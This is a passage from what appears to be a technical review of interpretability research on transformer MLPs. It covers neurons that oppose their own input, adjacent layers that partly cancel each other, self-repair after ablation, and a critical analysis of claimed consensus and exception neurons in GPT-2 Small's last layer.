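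Depletion also differs from suppression. Gurnee and colleagues define suppression neurons by the tokens whose logits they lower, whereas depletion depends on how a neuron's output relates to its own input. A depletion neuron can therefore promote a word. In OLMo-7B, both sets of reading weights of neuron 10900 in layer 29 respond when the stream points away from "these" and towards words such as "nowadays". The neuron then promotes "these", which makes sense before "these days", and this depletes the component of the stream that pointed away from "these".

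Another neuron in OLMo-7B usually does the opposite of what its weights suggest. The output vector of neuron 9634, in the last layer, promotes "again", while its gate and linear input weights both respond to "minus again". Because the two sets of input weights are similar, we would expect the gate value and linear input to share a sign on most tokens, which would make the activation positive. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, counted the signs on about 20 million tokens. The gate value was positive and the linear input negative on 67.7 per cent of them, so the neuron subtracted "again". It did so most strongly before words such as "meanwhile" and "instead", perhaps to keep the model from predicting "again" in their place.

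On another 17 per cent of tokens, both values were negative. A negative gate value gives a negative Swish, so the activation is positive and the neuron adds "again". The largest of these activations came where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, such as on the word "once". Here the depletion neuron reinforces a prediction already in the stream. These activations never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes are 3.48 and −5.12, so a search for its strongest activations would miss them.

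### Neurons that remove the token they detect

Models without gating have a different pattern. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied OPT, a family of ReLU models, and found neurons in the early layers that detect a specific token and then suppress it. The purpose may be to clear out the current word, since the stream at each position starts as that word's embedding and a word seldom follows itself. Gerstner and Schütze report that GPT-2's depletion neurons also lie mostly in earlier layers, but note that the OPT neurons may not meet their definition of depletion, because Voita and colleagues did not classify neurons by their weights.

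Oh and colleagues found opposition on a much larger scale in ungated GELU models that they trained, with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters. For each neuron, they took the direction in the residual stream that most increases its activation, averaged it over many tokens, and computed the dot product of this average with the neuron's output vector. In three 405-million-parameter models, the product was negative for 83.2 per cent of neurons, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons in each layer whose products were largest in magnitude, 98.5 per cent had negative products.

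The sign of the cosine is a weak criterion, since −0.01 counts as much as −0.7. Oh and colleagues therefore tested whether training matches output vectors to reading weights. They shuffled which output vector belonged to which neuron, leaving the weights themselves unchanged, and measured the symmetry of the layer's response to small changes in its input. In every trained model, the real pairing gave a more symmetric response than all of the shuffled ones, but at initialisation it was indistinguishable from a shuffle.

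The negative signs appear within the first few per cent of training, but not if the model trains on the same tokens in random order. They therefore depend on the structure of language and not just on how often words occur. Reversing the opposed output vectors in a trained model shifted its predictions towards common tokens.

### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

A layer may remove what any earlier layer wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that much of the opposition is between adjacent layers. They combined the outputs of each layer's attention block and MLP into one vector, then computed the cosine between these vectors for every pair of layers. They used about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, including several languages and some code.

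In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine between the vectors written by adjacent layers was about −0.2, and for some pairs of layers it reached −0.4. Layers further apart wrote vectors that were mostly at right angles or pointed slightly the same way. The opposition is clearest in the first two thirds of each model. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout after the attention and MLP blocks might explain its absence, since GPT-2 and Phi-3 both use it.

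If two layers' contributions have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, their reinforcement ratio is 0.8. The second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's contribution, but the cancelling component accounts for only 4 per cent of the second contribution's squared length, and the rest is orthogonal to the first contribution.

The effect is still well beyond chance. The cosine between two random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional stream has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Real layer outputs occupy fewer directions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared each layer's outputs with outputs its neighbour had produced independently. Against that baseline, a typical negative cosine is about three standard deviations from the mean. The cosines also form two groups, a large one around −0.2 and a smaller one around +0.1, and the researchers count any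 cosine below −0.1 as a correction.

With this cut-off, Llama 3.1 8B makes about 12.4 corrections on a line break and 7.6 on the word "sustainability", out of 31 pairs of adjacent layers. Numbers, dates and punctuation have high counts, and the marker that opens every text has none. The count also rises by about one for every 1,000 preceding tokens. Patrawala and colleagues infer that tokens whose meaning depends on context need more correction. The pattern fits, but they judged dependence on context by reading the lists of tokens and did not measure it.

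### Is it the MLP or the attention block?

Attention outputs in different layers tend to point in similar directions, whereas MLP outputs tend to oppose both the previous layer's MLP output and the attention output immediately before them. Patrawala and colleagues conclude that MLPs do most of the correction, though attention may supply the context that determines what to remove.

MLPs don't always have this role. *Semantic Gravity Wells* found the roles of the MLP and attention reversed in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when a prompt forbids the model to use a particular word. When the model used a strongly expected word despite the ban, the MLP raised that word's logit by 12.4 on average and attention lowered it by 0.8. When the model obeyed, the MLP raised it by 9.7 and attention lowered it by 1.2.

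The opposition between layers develops during pretraining. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven checkpoints each of OLMo 7B, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B. In OLMo 7B, they saw no consistent opposition 5 per cent of the way through training. It had begun to appear in the middle layers by 21 per cent, after about 0.5 trillion tokens, and then spread and strengthened. It therefore isn't built into the architecture or produced by later instruction tuning.

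### Changing the earlier layer's output

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to what the previous layer wrote, since two layers could also write opposing vectors because both respond to the same earlier information. They multiplied one layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2 before passing the stream to the next layer. As the factor increased, the cosine between the original contribution and the next layer's output became more negative, almost linearly, which shows that the next layer does respond to the previous layer's contribution.

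When the factor was 0, the cosine often became positive, most strongly in the earlier layers. This means the next layer adds some of what the previous layer would have written. The same straight line can produce this effect, even though it looks like a repair. Suppose the next layer always adds 0.1 units of the previous layer's direction based on other information, and removes 0.3 units for every unit the previous layer writes. The table shows the result for three factors.

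| Factor applied to the earlier layer's output | Added on other grounds | Removed in response | Next layer's net output along that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 1 (normal) | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

When the factor is 0, the removal stops and the 0.1 remains. No part of this example detects that a layer is missing. The real response starts to weaken when the earlier output is more than doubled.

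### Removing some directions and strengthening others

An average cosine of −0.2 could mean that a layer slightly weakens everything the previous layer wrote, or that it removes some parts completely and leaves the rest alone. To find out which, Patrawala and colleagues used the layer's Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. If the input changes by a small amount δ, the output changes by about Jδ. The residual stream also carries δ forward, so the total change after the layer is about δ + Jδ.

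They averaged J with its transpose and computed the eigenvectors of the result. Each eigenvalue shows how much the layer's output changes along its eigenvector for each unit added to the input in that direction. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer removes the whole unit, 0 means that it leaves the unit unchanged, and +0.5 means that one unit becomes 1.5. The eigenvalue does not measure any response in other directions.

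About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues in Llama 3.1 8B are negative. For 50 cases where adjacent layers opposed each other, the researchers examined the fifty eigenvectors along which the earlier layer had written most. Their eigenvalues clustered around −1 and +0.5, so the later layer deletes some parts of what it receives entirely and strengthens others. In 50 cases without opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. The fifty directions account for little more than 15 per cent of the variance in the earlier layer's contribution, so the result may not hold for the rest.

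Patrawala and colleagues suggest a "propose-and-reject" explanation, in which one layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next uses context to delete the wrong ones. For the "202" at the end of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They say they did not test this explanation, which would require identifying the deleted directions and checking whether they represent interpretations that the context rules out. A layer might instead delete temporary information once the next layer has used it, but it's unclear why it would do so this early, when later layers might still need it.

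Oh and colleagues studied the same kind of matrix for the MLP alone in their 405-million-parameter models. They examined the symmetric part of each Jacobian, which is the average of the matrix and its transpose. From the fifth layer to the twenty-first, negative eigenvalues contributed more than 90% of the sum of this part's squared eigenvalues. Shuffling the output vectors reduced that share to 50%. These MLPs therefore oppose most changes in their input because of how training paired reading weights with output vectors.

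Single neurons that oppose their own input explain only part of this. In the middle layers, they accounted for about a third of the Jacobian's symmetry, and the rest came from pairs of neurons that each read the direction the other writes. For example, let x and y be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose one neuron reads x and writes −y while the other reads y and writes −x. Both have an input–output cosine of 0, so classifying neurons individually would put them in the orthogonal-output class. If we ignore the activation function, an input of x + y produces −x − y, which cancels it, while an input of x − y produces x − y, which doubles it.

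### Why early enrichment and early correction can coexist

The study of gated neurons and the study of adjacent layers both include Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models. In the early-middle layers of these models, enrichment neurons outnumber depletion neurons, yet adjacent layers oppose each other. GPT-2 has depletion neurons in its earlier layers, but its adjacent layers don't systematically oppose each other. Opposition between a neuron's input and output weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for opposition between layers.

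One reason is that the two studies compare different vectors. The neuron's cosine compares its output with the direction it reads, whichever layers wrote that direction into the stream. The layer cosine compares one layer's total output with that of its immediate neighbour. A layer could strengthen what the embedding and the first few layers wrote while removing part of what the previous layer added. It could also remove what earlier layers wrote through pairs of neurons, as in the example above.

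The layer cosine includes attention and depends on which neurons are active on real text, whereas the neuron classes come from weights alone. Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation in OLMo-7B between a neuron's input–output cosine and how often its gate value is positive. Depletion neurons therefore tend to have positive gate values more often than enrichment neurons, so counting neurons gives too much weight to enrichment.

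The negative dip in Swish may add to this. Suppose a conditional enrichment neuron has a gate value of 3 when open and −1 when closed. Swish maps these values to 2.86 and −0.27, so the neuron enriches strongly when open and depletes weakly otherwise. If it is open on fewer than about 9 per cent of tokens, it depletes on average in response to a change along its linear input direction.

This may also explain why two studies of OLMo-1B disagree. Gerstner and Schütze looked only at the weights and found the usual pattern of early enrichment and late depletion. Oh and colleagues used the average response on real tokens, which includes the gate values, and found nearly the reverse among the strongest neurons. Through most of the model, these neurons' output vectors oppose what the neurons read, and they reinforce it only in the last layer. The two studies also select neurons differently, so the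 gates may not explain the whole difference. A more direct comparison would measure each neuron's contribution along the previous layer's output and add up these contributions for each class.

### Self-repair after an ablation

If later layers routinely remove part of what earlier components write, then ablating an earlier component should also change how much they remove. Researchers call the result self-repair, because the model's behaviour changes less than the ablated component's direct effect would suggest. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that later layers of Chinchilla 7B compensate when an earlier one is ablated, and that the model's late MLPs lower the logit of its top-ranked token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traces part of the effect to a few MLP neurons in late layers. These neurons normally oppose what an earlier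 attention head writes, and they do so less when the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct word's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1, so that together they add 2. If the head is removed, the neuron subtracts nothing, and the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. One third of the head's direct effect seems to have been repaired, although no component has added anything new.

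Rushing and Nanda attribute another part of self-repair to the final normalisation. For example, suppose a head contributes (4, 0, 0, 0) to a stream of (6, 2, 2, 2), and a word has the unembedding vector (1, 0.5, 0, 0). With RMSNorm, σ is 3.46 and the word's logit is 7/3.46, or 2.02. Without the head, the stream is (2, 2, 2, 2), σ falls to 2 and the logit is 3/2, or 1.5. If σ had stayed the same, the logit would be 0.87. The fall in σ therefore offsets about 55 per cent of the drop in the logit, without any later neuron changing its activation.

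Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that the neurons that seem to compensate for a removed component were already opposing it before its removal, in proportion to its signal. Deleting a component entirely tests only one level of that signal, so it can't distinguish this proportional response from a backup that switches on only after the component is gone.

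The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B each judged statements as true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the difference between the scores for the two answers. The researchers varied these core neurons in steps between their activation on the actual statement (λ = 1) and their activation on its partner (λ = −1). At λ = 0, the neurons are halfway between the two and carry no information about which statement the model is reading.

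For each later neuron or other direction, Ahmad and colleagues then measured its contribution E to the right answer's lead by replacing its activation with its value on the partner statement. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, a straight line fitted most of them well:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core neurons carry no signal, and γ is its response to the core signal. With own = 0.2 and γ = −1, for instance, the direction lowers the right answer's lead by 0.8 in the normal model and raises it by 0.2 when the core signal disappears. γ is the same in both cases, though an ablation would make the direction look like a backup that switches on after a loss. The contribution of such a backup would stay flat as the core signal weakened, up to some point, and then rise.

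Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which the paper calls counterweights, and positive for 16, which pass the core signal on. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, typically to within 9 per cent of each direction's range. γ tended to be larger in magnitude where the core neurons' output vectors aligned with the later direction's reading weights (rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82), which links the response to ordinary connections in the trained weights.

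Ahmad and colleagues also had GPT-2 Small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had described some attention heads as backups for this task. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights.

The proportional response is good evidence against emergency backups in these cases, but it is not good evidence that all self-repair has this one cause. The true-or-false experiment covers one task at a single token position. The 81 directions all promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for neurons in general. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 Small did not fit the rule.

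The experiments also provide little evidence about the normalisation effect that Rushing and Nanda reported. In the cases they checked, Ahmad and colleagues found that changes in normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response. But they replaced the core neurons' activations with those from the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm as deleting a large component can.

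## Does GPT-2's last MLP switch between consensus and exception handling?

In the cases so far, a neuron or layer plays much the same role from token to token. Peter Balogh (2026) argues in *Darkness Visible* that the last MLP of GPT-2 Small switches between two roles. He claims that on most tokens, seven "consensus" neurons are active and the layer adds little of use. On the others, most of the seven are inactive, an "exception" neuron is strongly active, and the layer changes the residual stream by a large amount. The exception neuron is N2123, which Stolfo and colleagues had already identified as one of the layer's six entropy neurons.

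Balogh first made the claim in a preprint from earlier in 2026. Both preprints study GPT-2 Small on about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text from WikiText-103. They give good evidence that the activity of these eight neurons is related, but much weaker evidence for a switch. They also disagree about which tokens are the exceptions.

### Ranking tokens by what a linear map misses

Balogh's method starts from the best linear imitation of the layer. If h is the layer's input, the part that the imitation misses is

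δ(h) = MLP(h) − (Ah + c)

Here A is a matrix and c a constant vector, both chosen to minimise the average squared length of δ. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, δ has an average length of 44.1, the highest of any layer. The layer's output has an average length of about 86, so δ is typically about half as long as the output.

Balogh then ranks tokens by the length of δ and compares how often each neuron is active on low-ranked and high-ranked tokens. Consensus neurons are more active on tokens the linear map fits well, and N2123 is more active on those it fits poorly.

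This ranking is biased towards some neurons, whatever their function. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on 10 per cent of tokens and 0 on the rest, and the input can't be used to predict linearly which tokens those are. The best linear map then predicts 0.3 for every token, so its error is 2.7 on the active tokens and only 0.3 on the others. N2123 is strongly active on about a tenth of tokens and, like other entropy neurons, has an unusually long output vector, so we should expect the tokens it is active on to rank high.

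*Darkness Visible* lists three criteria for a consensus neuron:

- It is active on more than 75 per cent of tokens.
- Its activity differs more than tenfold between the kinds of token that favour it most and least.
- Its output vector has a cosine above 0.4 with the layer's average output on high-consensus tokens.

Seven neurons meet the criteria: N2, N1245, N1831, N2361, N2460, N2600 and N2928. Balogh recovered the same seven when he reapplied the criteria to 512,000 tokens. But the third criterion is circular, because nobody can say which tokens have high consensus before choosing the consensus neurons, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

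The first preprint also compares tokens that Balogh calls "barely-nonlinear" with "linear-default" ones, again using δ, and this comparison picks out mostly different neurons. The eight neurons whose activity differs most between these two groups include only one consensus neuron, N2600, and do not include N2123.

The idea that only some tokens need the full MLP comes from another of Balogh's papers, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026). It reports that replacing an MLP with a linear map barely worsens the predictions at most layers and improves them at four. It also describes a gate, a small function trained to select for each token whether to use the full MLP. A gate that receives only the contextual part of the input works almost as well as one that receives everything, and the identity of the current token adds essentially nothing. Lists of words that need the nonlinearity in one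 sample of Wikipedia hardly predict which words need it in another (correlation 0.041).

This seems to conflict with the first preprint, which describes the last MLP as a rough part-of-speech tagger. In that preprint, one pattern among the eight neurons is 41 times as common on barely-nonlinear tokens as on linear-default ones, and it occurs mostly on words such as "a", "and" and "is". The results may differ because the length of δ doesn't necessarily match how much replacing the MLP worsens the prediction. A long δ can point in a direction that hardly affects the prediction.

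### From no consensus to full consensus

The consensus level of a token is the number of the seven neurons that are active on it. The first preprint reports these figures for GPT-2 Small:

| Consensus level | Share of tokens | N2123 active | Mean length of MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/7 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 |
| 1/7 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 |
| 2/7 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 |
| 3/7 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 |
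| 4/7 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 |
| 5/7 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 |
| 6/7 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 |
| 7/7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 |

N2123 is active less often at every step, and the output gets shorter. We calculate from the same figures that an average of 2.1 of the seven consensus neurons are active when N2123 is active, and 5.6 when it is not.

The seven neurons also tend to be inactive on the same tokens. On average, a neuron in this group is active on 74.5 per cent of tokens. If the neurons were independent, all seven would be inactive on at most 0.007 per cent of tokens, or about 35 of the 500,000. They are all inactive on 11,358.

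Full consensus, when all seven neurons are active, is less informative than the joint silences. Seven independent neurons with the same average rate would all be active on up to 13 per cent of tokens, compared with 25.9 per cent in the table. *Darkness Visible* gives higher rates for the same neurons, from 79 to 91 per cent. At those rates, all seven would be active together on 32 per cent of tokens if they were independent, and the observed share is 38 per cent. Neurons that are active on most tokens will often be active together by chance, so "consensus" suggests more coordination than these figures show.

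As a control, Balogh repeated the measurements in a GPT-2 Small with random weights. N2123's rate varied by less than 2 percentage points across the consensus levels in this model, compared with about 94 in the trained one. The gradient therefore comes from training and not from the architecture or the counting method alone.

Comparison with the untrained model can't rule out a selection effect. Balogh chose one set of neurons for being active on low-ranked tokens and N2123 for being active on high-ranked ones, and such neurons would tend to be active at different times even if neither responded to the other. Neurons drawn at random from the trained layer are a more relevant comparison if they are active about as often as the consensus neurons. Selection might explain the direction of the gradient, but probably not the whole drop from 94.7 to 0.5 per cent.

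### What "93–98% mutually exclusive" means

According to the first preprint, N2123 and the consensus neurons are 93 to 98 per cent mutually exclusive. This sounds as if they are active together on only 2 to 7 per cent of the tokens where N2123 is active. The measure is different:

exclusivity = 1 − (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

Since a consensus neuron is active on most tokens, the denominator is large even when the two neurons have nothing to do with each other. Take N2, which is active on about 76 per cent of tokens by the first preprint's count, and N2123, which is active on 11.3 per cent. If they were independent:

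1. Both would be active on 0.76 × 11.3, or 8.6 per cent of tokens.
2. At least one would be active on 76 + 11.3 − 8.6, or 78.7 per cent.
3. The exclusivity would be 1 − 8.6/78.7, or about 89 per cent.

The observed value is 95.7 per cent. Most of the headline figure therefore comes from how often each neuron is active.

A clearer measure is the share of N2123's active tokens on which N2 is also active. This is about 32 per cent, compared with the 76 per cent expected if the two neurons were independent. They are therefore active together much less often than chance would predict, but they still overlap considerably. The gradient also shows this overlap, with at least four of the seven consensus neurons active in more than a fifth of the cases where N2123 is active.

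### A switch or a gradual change?

Balogh describes the layer as making a binary decision about each token. If every token were in one of two states, each with its own typical output length, we could predict the lengths in the table above from N2123's activity. Fitting the two typical lengths to the ends of the table gives about 201 when N2123 is active and 69 when it isn't. We can then use these values to predict the lengths at the levels in between.

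| Consensus level | Predicted by two states | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 179 | 156 |
| 2/7 | 144 | 126 |
| 3/7 | 101 | 102 |
| 4/7 | 83 | 89 |
| 5/7 | 75 | 82 |
| 6/7 | 71 | 76 |

A two-state description matches the general shape but is off by up to 24, so output length depends on more than whether N2123 is active. About 72 per cent of all tokens lie at the intermediate levels.

The first preprint tests the binary account directly, using the eight neurons from the comparison of barely-nonlinear and linear-default tokens. Balogh trained a simple classifier to pick out the quarter of tokens with the longest δ. It was right 79.2 per cent of the time when its input was only whether each neuron was active, and 78.8 per cent when its input was the neurons' exact activations. He concludes that the exact values add nothing to the decision.

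But a classifier that always answered "not in the top quarter" would be right 75 per cent of the time. Both versions improve on this by only about 4 percentage points, so we can learn little from their similarity. A decision tree did slightly better, with 80.7 per cent accuracy against a baseline of 74.7. When Balogh used another tree to sort tokens into five groups instead of two, its accuracy was 34.7 per cent against a baseline of 25.2. Most of what determines a token's rank must lie outside the on-off states of these eight neurons, or in combinations that these simple models could not find.

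The exact activations did help to predict the length of the layer's output vector, explaining 36 per cent of its variation compared with 22 per cent for the on-off states. Balogh therefore calls the layer a hybrid, in which the choice is binary but the size of the correction is continuous.

His other argument for discrete decisions is that smooth formulas fail. He fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to what the linear map misses, and in the most nonlinear layers they explained at most 6 per cent of its variation. A low-degree polynomial worked well only for paragraph-break tokens. This rules out a simple polynomial, but not a complicated smooth function. In one set of checks on layer 9, the polynomials received only 10 to 100 summary dimensions of a 768-dimensional input, so they could also have missed the directions that matter. GPT-2's MLP is itself a smooth function, because GELU has no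 jumps. Whether it behaves like a switch depends on how sharply the activations change on real text, which a failed polynomial fit doesn't measure.

### Do the contributions cancel at full consensus?

In the first preprint, Balogh compares the layer to a voting system. He writes that the "votes" of the 3,072 neurons roughly cancel at full consensus, leaving a small output, and stop cancelling when consensus fails.

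He infers this from the length of the output, but length alone can't show it. An output of length 70 has a squared length of 4,900. If the squared lengths of the individual contributions also add up to 4,900, the reinforcement ratio is 1 and there is no net cancellation. If they add up to 19,600, the ratio is 0.25 and the contributions cancel heavily. The output could also be longer at 0/7 because some contributions are larger there, with no change in how the rest combine. *Darkness Visible* gives some support to this explanation, since it attributes 54 per cent of the output length on N2123's tokens to only five neurons.

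The seven consensus neurons do not cancel one another. Six of their output vectors have pairwise cosines between 0.52 and 0.73, and the seventh, N2600's, is nearly at right angles to the others. If all seven made contributions of equal length, their reinforcement ratio would be between 3.2 and 4.1. Any cancellation at full consensus would therefore have to involve the layer's other neurons. The third selection criterion is also evidence against cancellation, because it requires each consensus neuron's output vector to agree with the layer's average output on full-consensus tokens.

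N2123's output vector has a cosine of 0.838 with the average of the consensus neurons' output vectors. So if the layer does have two regimes, the neurons that define them push the residual stream in much the same direction. N2123 may partly replace the consensus neurons' output when they are inactive, which would make "exception" a misleading name, but Balogh's measurements don't test this.

Balogh notes the alignment and concludes that both regimes promote the same "safe" words, such as "the" and "and". This is doubtful, because N2123, like the other entropy neurons, writes almost entirely into directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The cosine between N2123's direction and the consensus neurons' average vector is 0.838, so about 70 per cent (0.838²) of the average vector's squared length lies along N2123's direction. Most of what the consensus neurons have in common should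 therefore have little direct effect on any logit. Projecting such a vector onto the vocabulary always gives a list of top tokens, even if their scores are tiny.

These neurons could still affect the prediction through σ. Five neurons supply over half of the output length on N2123's tokens, and three of them (N1611, N2123 and N2910) are entropy neurons. The long outputs at low consensus may therefore largely rescale the logits. Neither preprint cites the entropy-neuron paper or separates this rescaling from direct changes to the logits.

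### The preprints count different tokens as exceptions

The two preprints appear to apply their thresholds for calling a neuron "active" differently. In the first, N2123's activation exceeds 0.1 on 11.3 per cent of tokens. In *Darkness Visible*, the absolute value of its activation exceeds 0.1 on 70.9 per cent of tokens, and its activation exceeds 1.0 on 11.3 per cent. *Darkness Visible* therefore defines an exception as a token on which N2123's activation exceeds 1.0.

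GELU's negative range may explain part of the gap, although Balogh doesn't say so. For inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25, GELU's output is between −0.17 and −0.1. A rule based on absolute values counts the neuron as active on such tokens, while a rule that requires a value above 0.1 does not.

This can't be the whole explanation. *Darkness Visible* reports that N2123's activations form two clusters, a large one near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. GELU never goes below −0.17, so an activation of size 0.3 must be positive, and the first preprint's rule should have counted it. But if 11.3 per cent of tokens exceed 0.1 and 11.3 per cent also exceed 1.0, almost none lie in between, so there can't be a large cluster near 0.3. Either at least one of these descriptions is wrong, or the first preprint's threshold was not what it appears to be.

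The consensus counts differ as well:

| | First preprint | Second preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of consensus neurons active | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Tokens at 0/7 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Tokens at 7/7 | 25.9% | 38.1% |
| Typical tokens at 0/7 | Function words such as "a" and "the" | Paragraph breaks and rare word fragments |
| Typical tokens at 7/7 | Not function words in particular | Punctuation and function words |

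A change in the counting rule would produce this shift, because weakly negative activations would now count as active and raise the consensus level. The seven neurons average 74.5 per cent by the first preprint's count, so at least one fails the later requirement of more than 75 per cent.

The two sets of 0/7 tokens must be different in kind, assuming both papers report averages over them. In the first preprint, the next token is fairly easy to predict at 0/7. Even with the last MLP removed, perplexity there is 7.7, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.13 for the correct token. *Darkness Visible* reports that before the last MLP acts, the model's top token has a probability of only 0.057 at 0/7. On the same tokens, this figure would be at least 0.13, because the top token is never less probable than the correct one and an ordinary average is never lower than a geometric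 mean.

*Darkness Visible* characterises N2123 as a sign that the model doesn't yet know what is happening in the text. But in Stolfo and colleagues' repeated passages, N2123's average activation changed substantially in the second copy, where the next token is very easy to predict. The neuron also became much less active when they disabled the strongest induction head. These results fit the first preprint's account of easy-to-predict tokens better than the second's account of uncertainty, though N2123 may also respond to several different conditions.

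The claim of exclusivity also depends on the threshold. *Darkness Visible* includes a table that counts N2123 as active whenever its absolute value exceeds 0.1. In that table, five of the seven consensus neurons are active 0.96 to 1.01 times as often as usual when N2123 is active. The first preprint's formula would then give them an exclusivity of roughly 40 per cent. The opposition appears only when N2123 activates strongly, so including its weak activations obscures it.

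Balogh states that the results are qualitatively the same for any threshold between 0.01 and 1.0. The smallest spread he reports in N2123's activity across consensus levels is 0.11. If that is on the same scale as the main result of 0.94, the choice of threshold can shrink the spread more than eightfold.

### Is the pattern unique to the last layer?

The first preprint reports consensus structure in six of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers (0 and 7 to 11). Balogh describes single neurons marking the exceptions in layers 1 to 3, no clear pattern in layers 4 to 6, and larger consensus groups developing in the later layers.

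Exclusivity again needs a baseline, so the table shows what the measure would be if the exception neuron were independent of a consensus neuron active on 75 to 85 per cent of tokens. That range is an assumption based on the last layer.

| Layer | Exception neuron | Active on | Consensus neurons | Reported exclusivity | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N2053 | 9% | 1 | 94% | 91% |
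| 7 | N1990 | 8% | 1 | 99% | 92% |
| 8 | N589 | 27% | 3 | about 85% | 74–75% |
| 10 | N1858 | 20% | 3 | about 85% | 81% |
| 11 | N2123 | 11% | 7 | 93–98% | 89% |

On this measure, the evidence is thin for layers 0 and 10 and stronger for layers 7 and 8. Layer 9 has an exception neuron but no consensus neurons, yet the preprint lists it among the layers with a perfect consensus gradient without explaining what the gradient counts there. The preprint also reports three consensus neurons in layer 10 in one place and no clear group in that layer in another.

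*Darkness Visible* concludes instead that the readable structure exists only in the last layer. Balogh automatically searched all twelve layers for groups of exception neurons that are active on the same tokens. He measured the overlap between two neurons as one minus their exclusivity. The highest overlap outside the last layer was 0.384, in layer 10, compared with the 0.998 he reports for the last layer.

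The comparison is unfair, because 0.998 comes from neurons he had already identified in other ways. The automatic search found a best overlap of only 0.123 in the last layer, lower than in layer 10. It missed the structure in the one layer where he knew it existed, so its failure elsewhere is poor evidence that the other layers have none.

The two preprints also looked for somewhat different patterns, and a layer could have one without the other. The first looked for consensus neurons that fall silent when an exception neuron is active, while the second looked for exception neurons that are active together. Balogh later explained a pattern unique to the last layer by arguing that this layer is the last one that can adjust the prediction. He predicts that deeper models will have the same structure in their last MLP, but he hasn't tested this.

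### The tests on larger GPT-2 models

The first preprint also reports that the pattern does not appear clearly in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. Balogh tested this by measuring the neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small, using neuron 2123 as the exception neuron and a set including neurons 2 and 1245 as the consensus neurons.

A neuron's index has no meaning across models. Reordering an MLP's neurons, together with their weights, leaves its output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect similar neurons at position 2123 in two models. In effect, Balogh measured eight arbitrary neurons in each larger model. He acknowledges that these are different neurons from those in the smaller model and leaves a proper search to future work.

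In layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium, a middle layer of the model's 24, the seven supposed consensus neurons are all silent on 58 per cent of tokens, and no more than three are ever active together. Neuron 2123 is active on about 2 per cent of tokens however many of the seven are active, and the output length hardly changes. In the last layer of GPT-2 Large, neuron 2123 is active on 1.6 per cent of tokens when none of the seven is active, rising to 10.1 per cent when three are, and the output length increases slightly. This gradient, which the preprint calls mild, runs in the opposite direction to the one in GPT-2 Small.

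These results are a rough check with arbitrary neurons, since they show that not every set of eight neurons produces the gradient. The check is easy to pass, because most of these neurons are rarely active and could not have formed a consensus.

The results from the larger models don't show whether those models have their own consensus and exception neurons. Balogh suggests that a layer with only 3,072 neurons might have to switch sharply, and that wider layers can behave more smoothly. He cites the results as consistent with this idea, but they would be just as likely if both models had a perfect switch made of other neurons. The analysis would also be harder to replicate in gated models, because a single count of active neurons could assign the same consensus level to tokens with opposite contributions.

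## What does the layer do in each regime, and what controls it?

The consensus levels describe which neurons are active, not whether those neurons matter for prediction. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, the first of his two preprints, Balogh (2026) tested this by setting the entire output of GPT-2 Small's last MLP to zero and grouping the results by consensus level.

| Consensus level | Perplexity with the layer | Perplexity without it | Increase | Mean probability of the correct token, with the layer ÷ without it |
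|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/7 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% | 1.15 |
| 1/7 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 32.6% | 1.08 |
| 2/7 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% | 1.05 |
| 3/7 | 20.3 | 25.7 | 26.7% | 1.03 |
| 4/7 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% | 0.97 |
| 5/7 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 17.6% | 0.94 |
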